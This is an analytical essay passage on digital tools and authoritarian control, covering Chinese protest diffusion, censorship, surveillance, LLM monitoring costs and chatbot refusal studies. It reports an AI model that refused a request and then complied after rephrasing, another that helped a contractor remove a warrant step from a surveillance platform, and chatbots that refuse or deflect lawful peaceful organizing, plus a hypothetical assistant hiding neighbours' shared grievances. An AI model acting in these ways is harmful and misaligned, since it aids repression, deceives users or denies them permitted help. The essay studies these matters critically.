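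They estimate that because of Weibo, a protest in one city raised the chance of a protest somewhere else within two days by 17 percentage points, or 34% of the average chance. For strikes the increase was 21% of the average. Protests also spread from one cause to another. On 18 January 2013 a worker in Guangzhou set off a bomb in a protest over unpaid wages, killing one person and severely injuring seven, including himself. Weibo users in nine closely connected cities were the first to repost the news. Within two days, three of the nine had protests, about labour rules in Shanghai, a polluting factory in Shenzhen and confiscated land in Shanwei. The researchers found no sign that anyone had coordinated them.

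Small increases of this kind build on each other. Before Weibo, the cities that had protests in the same week never contained more than about 4% of China's population. The researchers estimate that by 2013 the largest one-week wave of protests would have reached cities with 6% of the population without Weibo and nearly 15% with it. These percentages include everyone who lived in those cities, and far fewer people protested.

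Almost none of this came from posts that told people where to go. In a random sample of 1,000 posts about protests, 15 called for action and two gave a time and place. Users had reposted the 15 calls for action 15 times in total, and the 164 posts that discussed what had caused a protest 3,389 times. Interviews at China Labour Bulletin suggest that strikers arranged the practical details by private message and used Weibo to attract attention.

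King and colleagues found that censors removed most posts about protests, while Qin and colleagues found millions still on Weibo. The teams studied different services, which may explain the difference. Weibo may have been harder to censor or more useful to leave alone. Posts there also spread quickly. Qin and colleagues estimate that about a third of the people who would have read a post had already done so by the time a censor deleted it.

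The results depend on the assumption that nothing else made these cities protest together more after 2009. Better connections may also have made protests easier for outsiders to hear about, although the researchers think their results still hold. If they are right, the government has to choose between allowing public discussion of grievances, which spreads protest, and suppressing that discussion, which leaves the government less informed.

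A wave of protests is not a network in Mann's sense. The villagers of Shanwei and the factory workers of Shanghai may have encouraged each other without having any direct contact, and most of the protests concerned matters that a local official could settle. The censors seem to have been much better at stopping protesters from organizing together than at stopping them from imitating each other.

### The open window that few students used

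People have always been able to get round the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. During the 2010s a tool for this cost less than $25 a month, but only about 3% to 5% of internet users regularly bypassed the firewall. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether price and inconvenience were the reason. From late 2015 they gave a random selection of about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities 18 months of free access to a good tool.

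Only 55% of the students who received just the tool activated it, while 86% of those who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service at the same time activated the subscription. Of the students who activated the tool, 27% soon stopped using it, which leaves about 40 active users for every 100 students offered access. Fewer than 5% of these users regularly read foreign news, or at most two of the original 100 students.

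Other students received encouragement along with the tool. Newsletters describing foreign news sites had no visible effect. Four quizzes offered prizes of $2.50 for answers that students could find on the Chinese-language site of the *New York Times*, and these raised reading time there to 5.6 minutes a week. Many of these students kept reading after the prizes stopped, and 23% later paid to renew their access.

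SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that students who read foreign news lost trust in the Chinese government, by 21.3%, and became 64% more likely to plan graduate study abroad. They did not become more likely to protest, and they passed on little of what they had learned. When one of these students knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it.

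Chen and Yang conclude that censorship works partly by keeping people unaware of what they are missing. They doubt that fear explains the students' lack of interest, because a $2.50 prize was enough to overcome it. Students also gave nearly the same answers about trusting the central government whether or not the survey method hid their individual replies. This is reasonable evidence about reading censored news and answering surveys, but organizing a protest is much more dangerous than either.

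The experiment weakens the first step of the liberation-technology argument. A hole in the firewall is a gap in state control, but a network can't grow there unless people have a reason to go. But demand can change. Chen and Yang cite research on the government's sudden blocking of Instagram in 2014, which led many users to get round the firewall for the first time. They also point out that their experiment changed the habits of a few hundred students, and that the government might react if millions started reading foreign news.

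### From buying support to finding opponents

Surveillance lets the police act on the people who send messages, unlike censorship, which acts on the messages themselves. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, starts from the problem that people hide their political views (preference falsification), so rulers can't tell committed opponents from people who are merely dissatisfied. A ruler without this information has to spend on everyone, through clinics, pensions and farm support, so that moderate critics don't join protests and committed opponents have nobody to lead. If digital surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper than spending on everyone. Xu therefore predicts that better surveillance will lead to more arrests and less spending on the public.

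China's police introduced the Golden Shield system in stages, which let Xu compare counties that had it with counties that did not yet have it. The first stage, complete in some places by 2005, linked population records to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a watch list bought a train ticket to Beijing to complain about local officials, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. The second stage added street cameras in about 660 counties and urban districts between 2008 and 2012.

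After the first stage, counties with the completed system increased their spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 3.6% to 11.6% more than other counties, depending on the statistical method. After the second stage, they held about 0.1 more political prisoners per county each year, an increase of roughly three-quarters over the average of 0.13. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in counties with the first-stage system, and the number of hospital beds grew 2.4% less in counties with the cameras. Welfare and public services did not shrink in absolute terms.

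The evidence on arrests seems stronger than the evidence on public spending. The spending records end in 2007, only two years after the first stage. For the second stage, Xu counts harvests of grain, cotton and oil crops as signs of government support for farmers, but harvests in counties that received city cameras may have changed because farmland was becoming suburbs. The lists of prisoners come from human rights groups, which can't hear of every arrest. By 2017 the gap in arrests between the two groups of counties had closed. Xu suggests that police had already arrested most of the dissidents or that people had learned to hide, but the data can't show which.

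Digital surveillance may also damage trust less than informers do. The Stasi's informers left East Germans less willing to trust each other decades later. In a survey experiment with Chinese students, Xu (2023) found that digital surveillance did less harm to trust between people and to the regime's legitimacy than surveillance by human agents, though both discouraged political participation. A government that replaces informers with cameras may therefore get similar obedience with less resentment, and it has less reason to worry about informers' loyalty.

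### Police purchases of facial recognition

Facial recognition was the first form of AI that Chinese police bought on a large scale. In 2018 a city police force in Heilongjiang province ordered a system able to cover at least 30 million people. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms, and found 28,023 public security contracts. They compared these contracts with 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database that automatically extracts events from news reports.

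Police bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras in the three months after unrest in their area. Forces that had bought more of the technology later hired fewer officers and put a larger share of them in skilled desk jobs.

It is harder to tell whether the technology worked, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to gather outdoors but is beyond police control. They found that weather favourable to protest led to less unrest where police had already bought a lot of facial recognition technology than where they had bought little, which is consistent with the technology deterring protest. They did not find this pattern for AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies, which suggests that the cities' wealth or modernity does not explain the result.

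The purchases also helped the firms. Within two years of its first contract from police in an area with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products (48.6%) than it otherwise would have, many of them for private customers. Such firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. The regime's spending on control thus paid for better tools, some of which other governments could buy.

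The fall in unrest should be interpreted cautiously. Only about a quarter of the recorded episodes were protests, and the rest were demands and threats. Qin and colleagues decided against using the same database for their own study because they found its Chinese data extremely noisy, although Beraja and colleagues report that its totals are close to Radio Free Asia's. If police with good cameras break up a crowd before a journalist hears of it, the database will not record the gathering. Police who bought facial recognition also bought other equipment and reorganized their staff, so the software may not explain the whole decline. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

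The design also measures how police cope with ordinary local trouble. It can't show what would happen if people in many cities became angry about the same thing in the same week.

### November 2022

By 2022 Chinese cities were under much closer surveillance than in the years Xu studied. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes growing repression and mass surveillance as the most significant change in Chinese politics and society between 2012 and 2020. During the pandemic, people also had to show health codes on their phones to enter shops, stations and offices, and a red code meant quarantine. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou turned the codes of more than 1,300 people red to stop them protesting about frozen bank deposits.

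On 24 November a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi, in the far west, killed ten people. Much of the city had been under lockdown for more than three months, and many people believed barriers had trapped the victims, which officials denied. Residents of Urumqi protested the next day. On 26 November people in Shanghai brought flowers and candles to a street named after Urumqi, and by that night some were calling for Xi Jinping to step down. Over the weekend crowds gathered in more than a dozen cities and on many university campuses.

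No organization called on people to gather. As in Leipzig, they needed an obvious place to go, and the street's name made it one. Many held up blank sheets of paper, whose meaning everyone understood but which gave censors no words to search for. Users posted videos faster than censors could delete them, often flipping or filtering them to defeat automatic matching. Others sent their videos to Li Ying, a Chinese artist in Italy, who published them on Twitter. People in China could see them there by using the kind of tool for bypassing censorship that students in Chen and Yang's study had ignored.

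The lockdown policy had done much to unite people. Chinese protesters usually have separate local grievances, but lockdowns had confined factory workers, students and homeowners under rules that the national leadership publicly defended. State ownership had similarly given Polish workers a common opponent.

Surveillance did little to stop the first crowds, but it did a lot to prevent more from forming. Phone masts record which phones are nearby, and within a day or two police were calling or visiting people whose phones had been close to a protest. One man in Beijing who had covered his face with a balaclava and goggles told reporters that police had found him this way. Officers also filled the meeting places and stopped pedestrians to search their phones for foreign apps. Most of the street protests in China were over within days, whereas the crowds in Leipzig had grown for weeks as people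 saw others return safely.

The government nevertheless changed its policy. On 7 December it ended most compulsory testing, allowed people with mild infections to stay at home, and dropped the health code for most public places. The protests were probably not the only reason. The government had already relaxed some rules on 11 November, the virus was spreading despite the lockdowns, and local governments were running out of money for them. The timing suggests that the protests hastened a change that was coming anyway.

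The protesters had leverage because the controls required so much cooperation. Officials could arrest a few hundred people, but they could not test and confine whole cities if residents refused to queue or pulled down the fences. The protesters lost this leverage when the policy ended, and they had built no organization that could make another demand. After the government had lifted most of the controls, police continued to arrest people who had attended the vigils, including Cao Zhixin, a young book editor in Beijing. They released her on bail in April 2023.

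## Monitoring with language models since 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, four days after the first vigil in Shanghai. Phone records had shown Chinese police who was near the vigils, but not why they were there. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can help police work out people's reasons because they can process people's messages and make a good guess at what they mean.

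### From matching words to judging meaning

Earlier automatic censorship relied mostly on lists of forbidden words, and people got round it with puns and nicknames. When censors blocked the date of the 1989 massacre, 4 June, Chinese internet users wrote "May 35th" instead. Facial recognition can identify a person in a crowd, but it can't tell an organizer from a passer-by. Human readers handled anything that needed judgement. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a "public opinion monitoring" industry that employs tens of thousands of people in China and has struggled to keep up with the volume of online conversation.

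If a factory worker messaged colleagues to invite them for a walk on Sunday, a keyword filter would let the message through, but a language model also given last month's complaints about unpaid wages might flag it as a planned protest. The flag could well be correct, because Chinese protesters have often called a march a "walk". The model can also recognize sarcastic praise, translate a dialect, and compare thousands of messages to identify whose suggestions other people follow.

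TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine*, published in March 2025, describes a leaked database of 133,000 examples that someone in China was using to prepare a language model to flag content the government would consider sensitive. The examples include a complaint about rural poverty, a news report about a corrupt Party member, and a plea for help against police who were extorting money from entrepreneurs. One example, which a list of banned words would be unlikely to catch, uses the old saying "When the tree falls, the monkeys scatter", about followers who desert a leader once he loses power.

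It isn't publicly known who built the system or whether it ever ran on a live platform. The database is good evidence of what its makers wanted to catch, but weaker evidence of what Chinese censors use.

### What it costs to read everything

Suppose a billion people each send 100 messages a day, and the average message is 30 tokens long. A token is a short piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word. The messages would total 3 trillion tokens a day. In August 2025 OpenAI charged five cents per million input tokens for GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its new range. At that price, reading every message would cost $150,000 a day, or about $55 million a year.

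The actual cost would be higher. The model also has to write a verdict, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. At 40 cents per million tokens, a one-token verdict on each message adds $40,000 a day. Short messages also mean little without context. If the model reads 270 tokens of earlier conversation with each new message, the cost of reading rises tenfold, to $1.5 million a day or about $550 million a year. China spends roughly $200 billion a year on public security, so the total would still be less than 0.3% of that budget.

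Prices have also kept falling. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If that applied to reading messages, the $150,000 job of August 2025 would have cost about $11,500 by August 2026. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. At the slower rate, the job would have cost about $46,000 by then.

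Human readers could not do this at any realistic price. Someone who judged a message every 3.6 seconds for eight hours would get through 8,000 a day, so judging 100 billion messages in a day would take 12.5 million full-time readers. That is one person in 80, close to the share of East Germans who worked for the Stasi.

Getting hold of messages may be harder than reading them. The company that runs WeChat, China's main messaging app, can read what its users send, and the state can require it to cooperate. Signal and WhatsApp encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipients can read them. To monitor their users, a government has to break into phones, get an informer into the group, or ban the app and watch for people who still use it. Monitoring messages also misses conversations that people have in person, such as at home.

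### A million false alarms

Suppose 10,000 of the billion people are organizing against the regime, and a model catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. That would be remarkably good for a judgement about people's intentions. The model would flag 9,900 organizers and 999,990 other people, so only about one in 100 flagged people would be an organizer.

The usual remedy is to test the flagged people again. If the second test is just as accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, false alarms fall to about 1,000, and roughly nine in ten of the people still flagged are organizers.

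In practice, the two tests will tend to make the same mistakes. The secretary of a football supporters' club, who tells many people where to meet and complains about the police, can look like an organizer, and so can a labour lawyer who discusses strikes all day. If the second test also judges people by their messages, it will probably flag such people too, especially if both models learned from similar text or from labels written by the same officials. Suppose that a tenth of the people wrongly flagged by the first test look enough like organizers that the second always flags them too.

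| | Organizers flagged | Other people flagged | Organizers as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 9,900 | 999,990 | 1% |
| Two tests with independent errors | 9,801 | 1,000 | 91% |
| Two tests, with a tenth of false alarms fooling both | 9,801 | 100,900 | 9% |

The tests can also miss the same organizers. The 100 people who escaped the first test may be the most careful, who never discuss plans by phone, in which case a second reading of their messages won't find them. Using different kinds of evidence, such as travel records or interviews, would make the tests' errors overlap less, but interviewing a million people would take a great many police officers.

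In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, the political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call the underlying problem the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Any system that scores people by risk needs a threshold for action. A low threshold punishes and angers many innocent people, while a high one misses real opponents. They expect regimes to swing between these errors, tightening controls at sensitive moments and then abruptly loosening them. They argue that more data and better engineering will not remove the problem.

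They are right that some error will remain, but the amount matters. With a fixed model, a ruler can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, but a better model can reduce both. If the false alarm rate in the example fell from 0.1% to 0.001%, a single test would wrongly flag about 10,000 people, few enough for a large police force to handle.

Their main example, the end of China's zero-COVID policy, also fits awkwardly. The lockdowns deliberately confined whole districts, so most people's confinement did not result from a model misjudging them.

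A regime may also care little about false alarms. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six state AI systems, including the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which picks out suspects in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs. According to a leaked official bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them for "education and training", meaning the internment camps, and formally detained another 706. This was before language models, but it shows that a government needs little accuracy when it is willing to lock people up on suspicion and few others can object. Mistakes are more dangerous to a regime when they affect people with leverage, such as the urban majority under lockdown in 2022.

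### Proposals and pilots

Much of the published evidence concerns planned systems rather than working ones. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts that appeared to belong to people working for Chinese government bodies. One user wanted project plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would scan Facebook, X, YouTube and other sites for political, ethnic and religious content. Another wanted help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs were travelling.

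Neither user asked ChatGPT to do any monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that either tool was ever used. OpenAI thought the activity was typical of individuals rather than large-scale adoption by institutions. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) found similar activity in accounts probably from China, whose users wanted help designing social media monitoring systems and political cartoons.

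In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned an account that it linked to S2T, a commercial intelligence firm. The user had given Claude social media posts in batches of about 25 and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating for each answer. Anthropic judged that the work was still a pilot.

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that the Chinese government is developing models to monitor text, video and audio in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and has begun testing some of them. Commercial models such as DeepSeek handle these languages poorly because few customers would pay for better support, so the state is funding the work.

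The demand for such models has probably grown since China's Ethnic Unity Law took effect in 2026. The law forbids parents to teach their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) observe in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that only AI could realistically supply enough labour to enforce a law this broad, but they question the common assumption that the necessary systems already exist. A conversation in Uyghur at home is still a gap in monitoring unless a device records it and a model can interpret it.

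### Systems in use

Online censorship is the clearest case of AI in routine use. Ryan and colleagues find that AI now does much of this work in China, flagging and deleting banned material within seconds. In the early 2010s, human censors were slow enough that many users saw a post before it disappeared. Faster deletion should reduce the audience that helped protests spread.

Chinese law makes companies responsible for what their users post, which has created a market for censorship tools. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell theirs to smaller firms, much as Buddhist temples once earned money from certifying parishioners. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) also describes censorship as the work of both public bodies and private companies. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for content censors and found that firms were still hiring people for cultural and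 political judgement that software lacked, though the researchers expect this need to shrink.

Evidence on police use comes mainly from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers surveillance operations the company disrupted between January and July. A Chinese municipal cyber police unit used Claude to collect online posts, query a government surveillance database and send its superiors daily reports. One account it tracked belonged to Li Ying, the artist in Italy who published videos of the 2022 protests. A local state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad and wrote a manual so that other staff could do the same.

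Another Chinese operation compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Taiwanese Presbyterians and Falun Gong practitioners, using templates with a space for each target's exploitable weaknesses. Anthropic believes that a single office was doing work that once took many teams of analysts, and that it produced thousands of investigations a month.

In Mali, one consultant used Claude to build a national surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. The platform collects call records, texts and voice calls, recognizes the same voice on different SIM cards, flags people who use encryption, and infers secret meetings. It can write a file on the user of any phone number, and the consultant had Claude remove the step that required a warrant. What Mann calls infrastructural power used to take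 generations of officials to build, but a poor state acquired a good deal of it from one contractor. It is unknown how often Malian officers act on what the platform finds.

Anthropic banned the consultant, but the platform and its models run on Mali's own computers, so it kept working. Other governments could also run such platforms locally. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best downloadable models that run on a consumer graphics card are at most about a year behind the leading ones.

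The company's safeguards worked inconsistently. Claude refused to prepare one weekly report on suppressing unrest, but the user rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". In another Chinese case, Claude complied over many sessions. Human agents sometimes refuse orders too, but asking a model again takes almost no effort, and the model does not warn the target.

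These findings have had little independent checking. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) describes a commentary by researchers at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital surveillance, but every case in the commentary comes from Anthropic's report. Anthropic also sees only its own users. Security services with good models of their own would not appear in its records, so the report may show the habits of offices that lacked such models.

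### The Geedge leak

A leak of more than 500 gigabytes of files on 11 September 2025 revealed a different kind of monitoring. The files came from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, and a laboratory that works with it, and include source code, work logs and internal messages. They show that Geedge served governments in Xinjiang, Jiangsu and Fujian and exported its equipment. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* identifies the company's chief scientist as Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall. Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* describes the exports as a packaged version of the Great Firewall for partner governments.

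Geedge's main product, which is not a language model, inspects network traffic to work out which sites and apps people are using, and blocks what the operator chooses, including tools for getting round censorship. It can reveal that someone uses an encrypted app without revealing what they write. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports that Frontiir, an internet provider in Myanmar, had Geedge hardware in its data centres, though Frontiir denied helping with censorship or surveillance.

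The leak is unusually strong evidence because outsiders can examine the product itself. *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (Ablove, Walker and colleagues, 2026) is based on running the leaked code rather than on sales brochures.

### Monitoring by American agencies

The United States government also uses AI to examine what people post. In March 2025 journalists reported that the State Department was planning an AI-assisted review of the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students, to find apparent Hamas supporters whose visas it could revoke. That October, three trade unions sued over the monitoring of visa holders. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026) describes government agencies increasingly using AI to monitor the accounts of protesters, students and journalists. The organization campaigns for limits on the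 practice, and there is less public evidence about this monitoring than the leaked files provide about Geedge.

Much of the American equipment belongs to private contractors. The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026) discusses several, including Flock, whose cameras read number plates. Sania and colleagues include Flock's system in their comparison and find that weak compliance by users can make human oversight meaningless in democracies as well as autocracies. An essay in Lawfare argues that AI policing removes checks on executive power by concentrating that power in fewer hands.

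The United States is still far from a fused regime. Unions can sue the government, newspapers can publish what they learn, and the companies that supply the tools can refuse a contract. These limits come from organizations with their own power, and better software alone does not remove them.

### What fear does to the data

Monitoring changes what people write, which may make their writing less informative. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes the political scientist Eddie Yang, who calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". People who fear punishment hide their opinions, and censors delete much of what bolder people write. The text left for training a model therefore contains few honest examples of dissent. In a study of Chinese censorship, Yang found that AI became less accurate as repression increased. Accuracy fell most during crises, when people suddenly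 wrote what they thought.

In 2022, Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace warned more broadly that machine learning could give autocrats a false impression of consensus and hide divisions in society until it was too late. Kuran's theory of preference falsification suggests the same danger, since a model given only public statements will classify the greengrocer as a supporter of the Party.

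The newest models avoid part of Yang's problem because they learn from text written all over the world, including places where people criticize governments freely. Yang found that data from free countries improved AI's ability to censor, and the Chinese police officers who used Claude were using a model that an American company had trained on the open internet. Such a model can recognize a complaint that no Chinese censor has labelled. It still can't detect an opinion that nobody has written down, and people who learn that the state reads their private messages may stop expressing opinions there too.

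In *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) use a formal model to show that heavy repression can leave a dictator's popularity unclear to opponents as well as to the dictator. A ruler who can't tell how many people are angry may still be safe if the angry people can't tell either. The ruler is in danger when an event such as the Urumqi fire shows everyone at once how widespread the anger is.

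### Officials who look away

The people who run a monitoring system have their own interests. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that Beijing judges local officials by targets for preventing unrest, which gives them reason to manipulate the figures. An official might falsely report that a county is calm, or flag harmless people to look vigilant. A model trained on such reports would learn patterns in how officials misreport as well as in how the public behaves.

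Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarizes an argument made with the security expert Bruce Schneier that AI could also help autocrats watch their subordinates, for example by flagging a change in an official's spending without relying on an informer. China has tried this with its Zero Trust system, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and, according to a 2019 report in the *South China Morning Post*, caught 8,721 officials in misconduct such as embezzlement. The officials who could have made the system work were among those it was designed to catch. It covered only about 30 counties and cities, and several of them switched it off.

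A warning also has no effect until someone acts on it. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that autocrats still depend on people to carry out coercion, and that these people can shirk, disobey or defect. In Leipzig in 1989, the police let the crowd pass even though the Stasi had known it was coming. Better predictions would not have changed this, but they might have helped the Stasi break up the prayer groups years earlier, when a few officers could have done it.

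### Protest counts and Iran's shutdown

Protests continue in China despite the new tools. China Dissent Monitor, a Freedom House project that has recorded protests since June 2022, counted nearly 1,400 in the third quarter of 2025, about 45% more than a year earlier. Many concerned unpaid wages, unfinished housing or land. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) rejects the assumption that AI gives autocracies a one-sided advantage. Kevin Slaten, one of the paper's co-authors, has worked on the monitor.

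The count is a weak test of that claim. The monitor depends heavily on posts and videos that escape the censors, so the count could rise partly because collection improved, or fall because censorship did. An economic slump also gives people more reasons to protest, whatever tools the police use. Even 1,400 protests in three months is only about one for every million people in China. Above all, the monitor counts gatherings, while a regime worried about its survival would care more about the links between them. The numbers are consistent with a government that tolerates small wage disputes but still prevents anyone from forming another Solidarity.

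A much larger crisis began in Iran on 28 December 2025, when shopkeepers in Tehran started protesting over the collapse of the currency. Demonstrations spread across the country. On 8 January 2026 the government cut off nearly all internet access, and its forces killed large numbers of protesters over the following days. The government later acknowledged 3,117 deaths, and human rights groups gave higher figures.

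A shutdown is a crude tool for a state with good monitoring, because it hurts the economy and stops people from sending messages the security services want to read. Iran's decision suggests that it could not identify the organizers fast enough, or that the crowds no longer depended on organizers. Anthropic's findings fit the first possibility. One Iranian security organization, with offices across the provinces, claimed to have monitored and profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year, or about one in 14,000. In 2026, its operators and another unit were still using Claude to fix the same faults in the central case-management system, without sharing code.

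But the shutdown also hid the killings from the outside world, so the government would have had a reason to impose it even if the monitoring had worked perfectly. Iran's systems were probably also well behind China's, so their failure is weak evidence of what the best available tools could do. The protesters also did not win. Mubarak fell in 2011 despite his shutdown, but Iran's rulers, unlike him, had security forces willing to shoot, and the crowds left the streets.

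## AI as go-between and as replacement for people

Iran's rulers survived in January 2026 because enough soldiers and police obeyed orders to shoot. With better monitoring, the rulers might have known sooner whom to arrest, but they would still have needed people to make the arrests, guard the prisons and keep the oil flowing. The strongest case that a regime could close its gaps for good therefore requires more than monitoring. People would deal with each other mainly through AI systems that the regime controls, so opponents would rarely meet. Machines would do the work and the fighting, so opponents who did meet would have nothing to withhold. Software that never ages would keep carrying out the founders' aims after they died.

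### How an assistant can keep people apart

Mediation means routing contact between people, or between people and information, through a system someone controls. Suppose 400 tenants of a state housing company receive the same unfair bill, and each asks an AI assistant about it. The assistant explains the bill, drafts a polite complaint and sends it to the right office. If a tenant asks whether the neighbours have the same problem, it replies that it can't discuss other people's affairs and recommends the official complaints line. It may arrange refunds for the angriest tenants. Every tenant gets some help and no one is punished, but none of them learns that the others received the same bill.

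An assistant that arranges purchases and deliveries could also remove contact that people make for non-political reasons. Early Christianity spread among people who had met through work, trade or a shared household. If software finds the buyer, negotiates the price and books the courier, the buyer and seller may never speak.

In Kuran's model of protest, such a system would have to hide little to stop a protest from growing. Take ten people whose private preferences for the opposition are 1, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1. Each joins a protest once the visible share of the group protesting reaches 1 minus that number. The first person protests alone, the second sees 10% protesting and joins, and so on until all ten are protesting. Suppose instead that they hear about protests only through an assistant that reports half the true turnout. The second person needs to see 10% but sees 5% and stays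 at home, so the protest never grows beyond one person, even though nobody's private preference has changed.

People also see events for themselves, so no AI assistant could have hidden 70,000 marchers from the residents of Leipzig. An assistant would be better able to keep people apart at an earlier stage, when a network consists of a few dozen people trying to find each other.

### China's rules for chatbots

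China already regulates what AI systems may say. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion or undermines national unity and social stability. Companies must also show that their training data are lawful, screen out illegal content and retrain models that produce it.

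Article 17 covers services that can influence public opinion or have "the capacity for social mobilization". Their providers must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. The agency counted 238 services that completed registration in 2024. It also audits the companies' answers to politically sensitive questions. From April to July 2025, it ran a campaign in which several firms tightened their filters.

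The government makes private companies censor their chatbots, as it does with social media, and punishes those that censor too little. But as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, researchers can find and count deleted posts, whereas only the user sees a chatbot's refusal. A chatbot's restrictions also cover tasks that platforms never policed, such as drafting a letter or planning a meeting.

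### What Chinese chatbots refuse

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones in 2023 and 2025, asking each question 100 times. They took their topics from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages the government had individually blocked. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

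Some of the answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

Learning from a censored internet doesn't seem to fully explain why Chinese models do badly on these questions. If it did, asking in English should have helped a great deal, but the language made much less difference than the model's country of origin. The gap between Chinese and American models was also considerably smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu think that companies restrict their models to comply with the rules, though they stress that their comparison can't prove it. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the rules took effect, which fits their explanation, but one early model is weak evidence.

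The restrictions are narrow. When *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested a much wider range of subjects, DeepSeek's overall refusal rate was 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, between GPT-5's 1.2% and GPT-4.1's 3.9%. DeepSeek's refusals clustered on topics such as the persecution of intellectuals in China, so someone who uses it for recipes and homework would have little reason to suspect censorship. Russia has similar models. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), GigaChat and YandexGPT had very high refusal rates when researchers asked in Russian about political figures, although some refusals may only mean that a model did not recognize the name.

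Questions about dissidents test access to information. Liu and colleagues came closer to testing mediation by asking models to help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They wrote 216 requests on 18 topics, varying whether a request only expressed an opinion or involved organizing people, whether it supported or opposed the government, and whether it was set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Versions set in different places differed only in the city names and the word for the government.

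| Share of requests refused (in English) | Four Chinese models | Four American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organizing people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Only expressing an opinion | 32.6% | 0.5% |

The Chinese model Kimi gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the researchers changed the city to a Chinese one, it refused and pointed to official channels. Chinese models refused requests to organize people only slightly less often when the organizing supported the government. They refused 53.7% of these pro-government requests, compared with 23.6% of requests merely to praise the government. Human censors in China had similarly deleted posts supporting Chen Fei, an environmental activist whom the central government itself supported.

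In Chinese, the models deflected requests more often than they refused them, for example by sending the user to an official office or giving heavily qualified advice. Such replies made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. The housing assistant in the example above would also deflect requests, so a count of refusals would miss this behavior.

The chatbots also blocked more than the human censors, who had mostly left criticism alone. The Chinese models refused 42% of requests that criticized the government without organizing anyone. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of helping, three of the four correctly labelled 95% of such criticism as non-mobilizing.

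One likely reason is that a company risks punishment for giving a forbidden answer but loses little by refusing to give a permitted one. This caution means the government learns less from complaints than it could. The caution also fits Mann's view of the division of labour, because the companies control the tools and use them partly to protect themselves.

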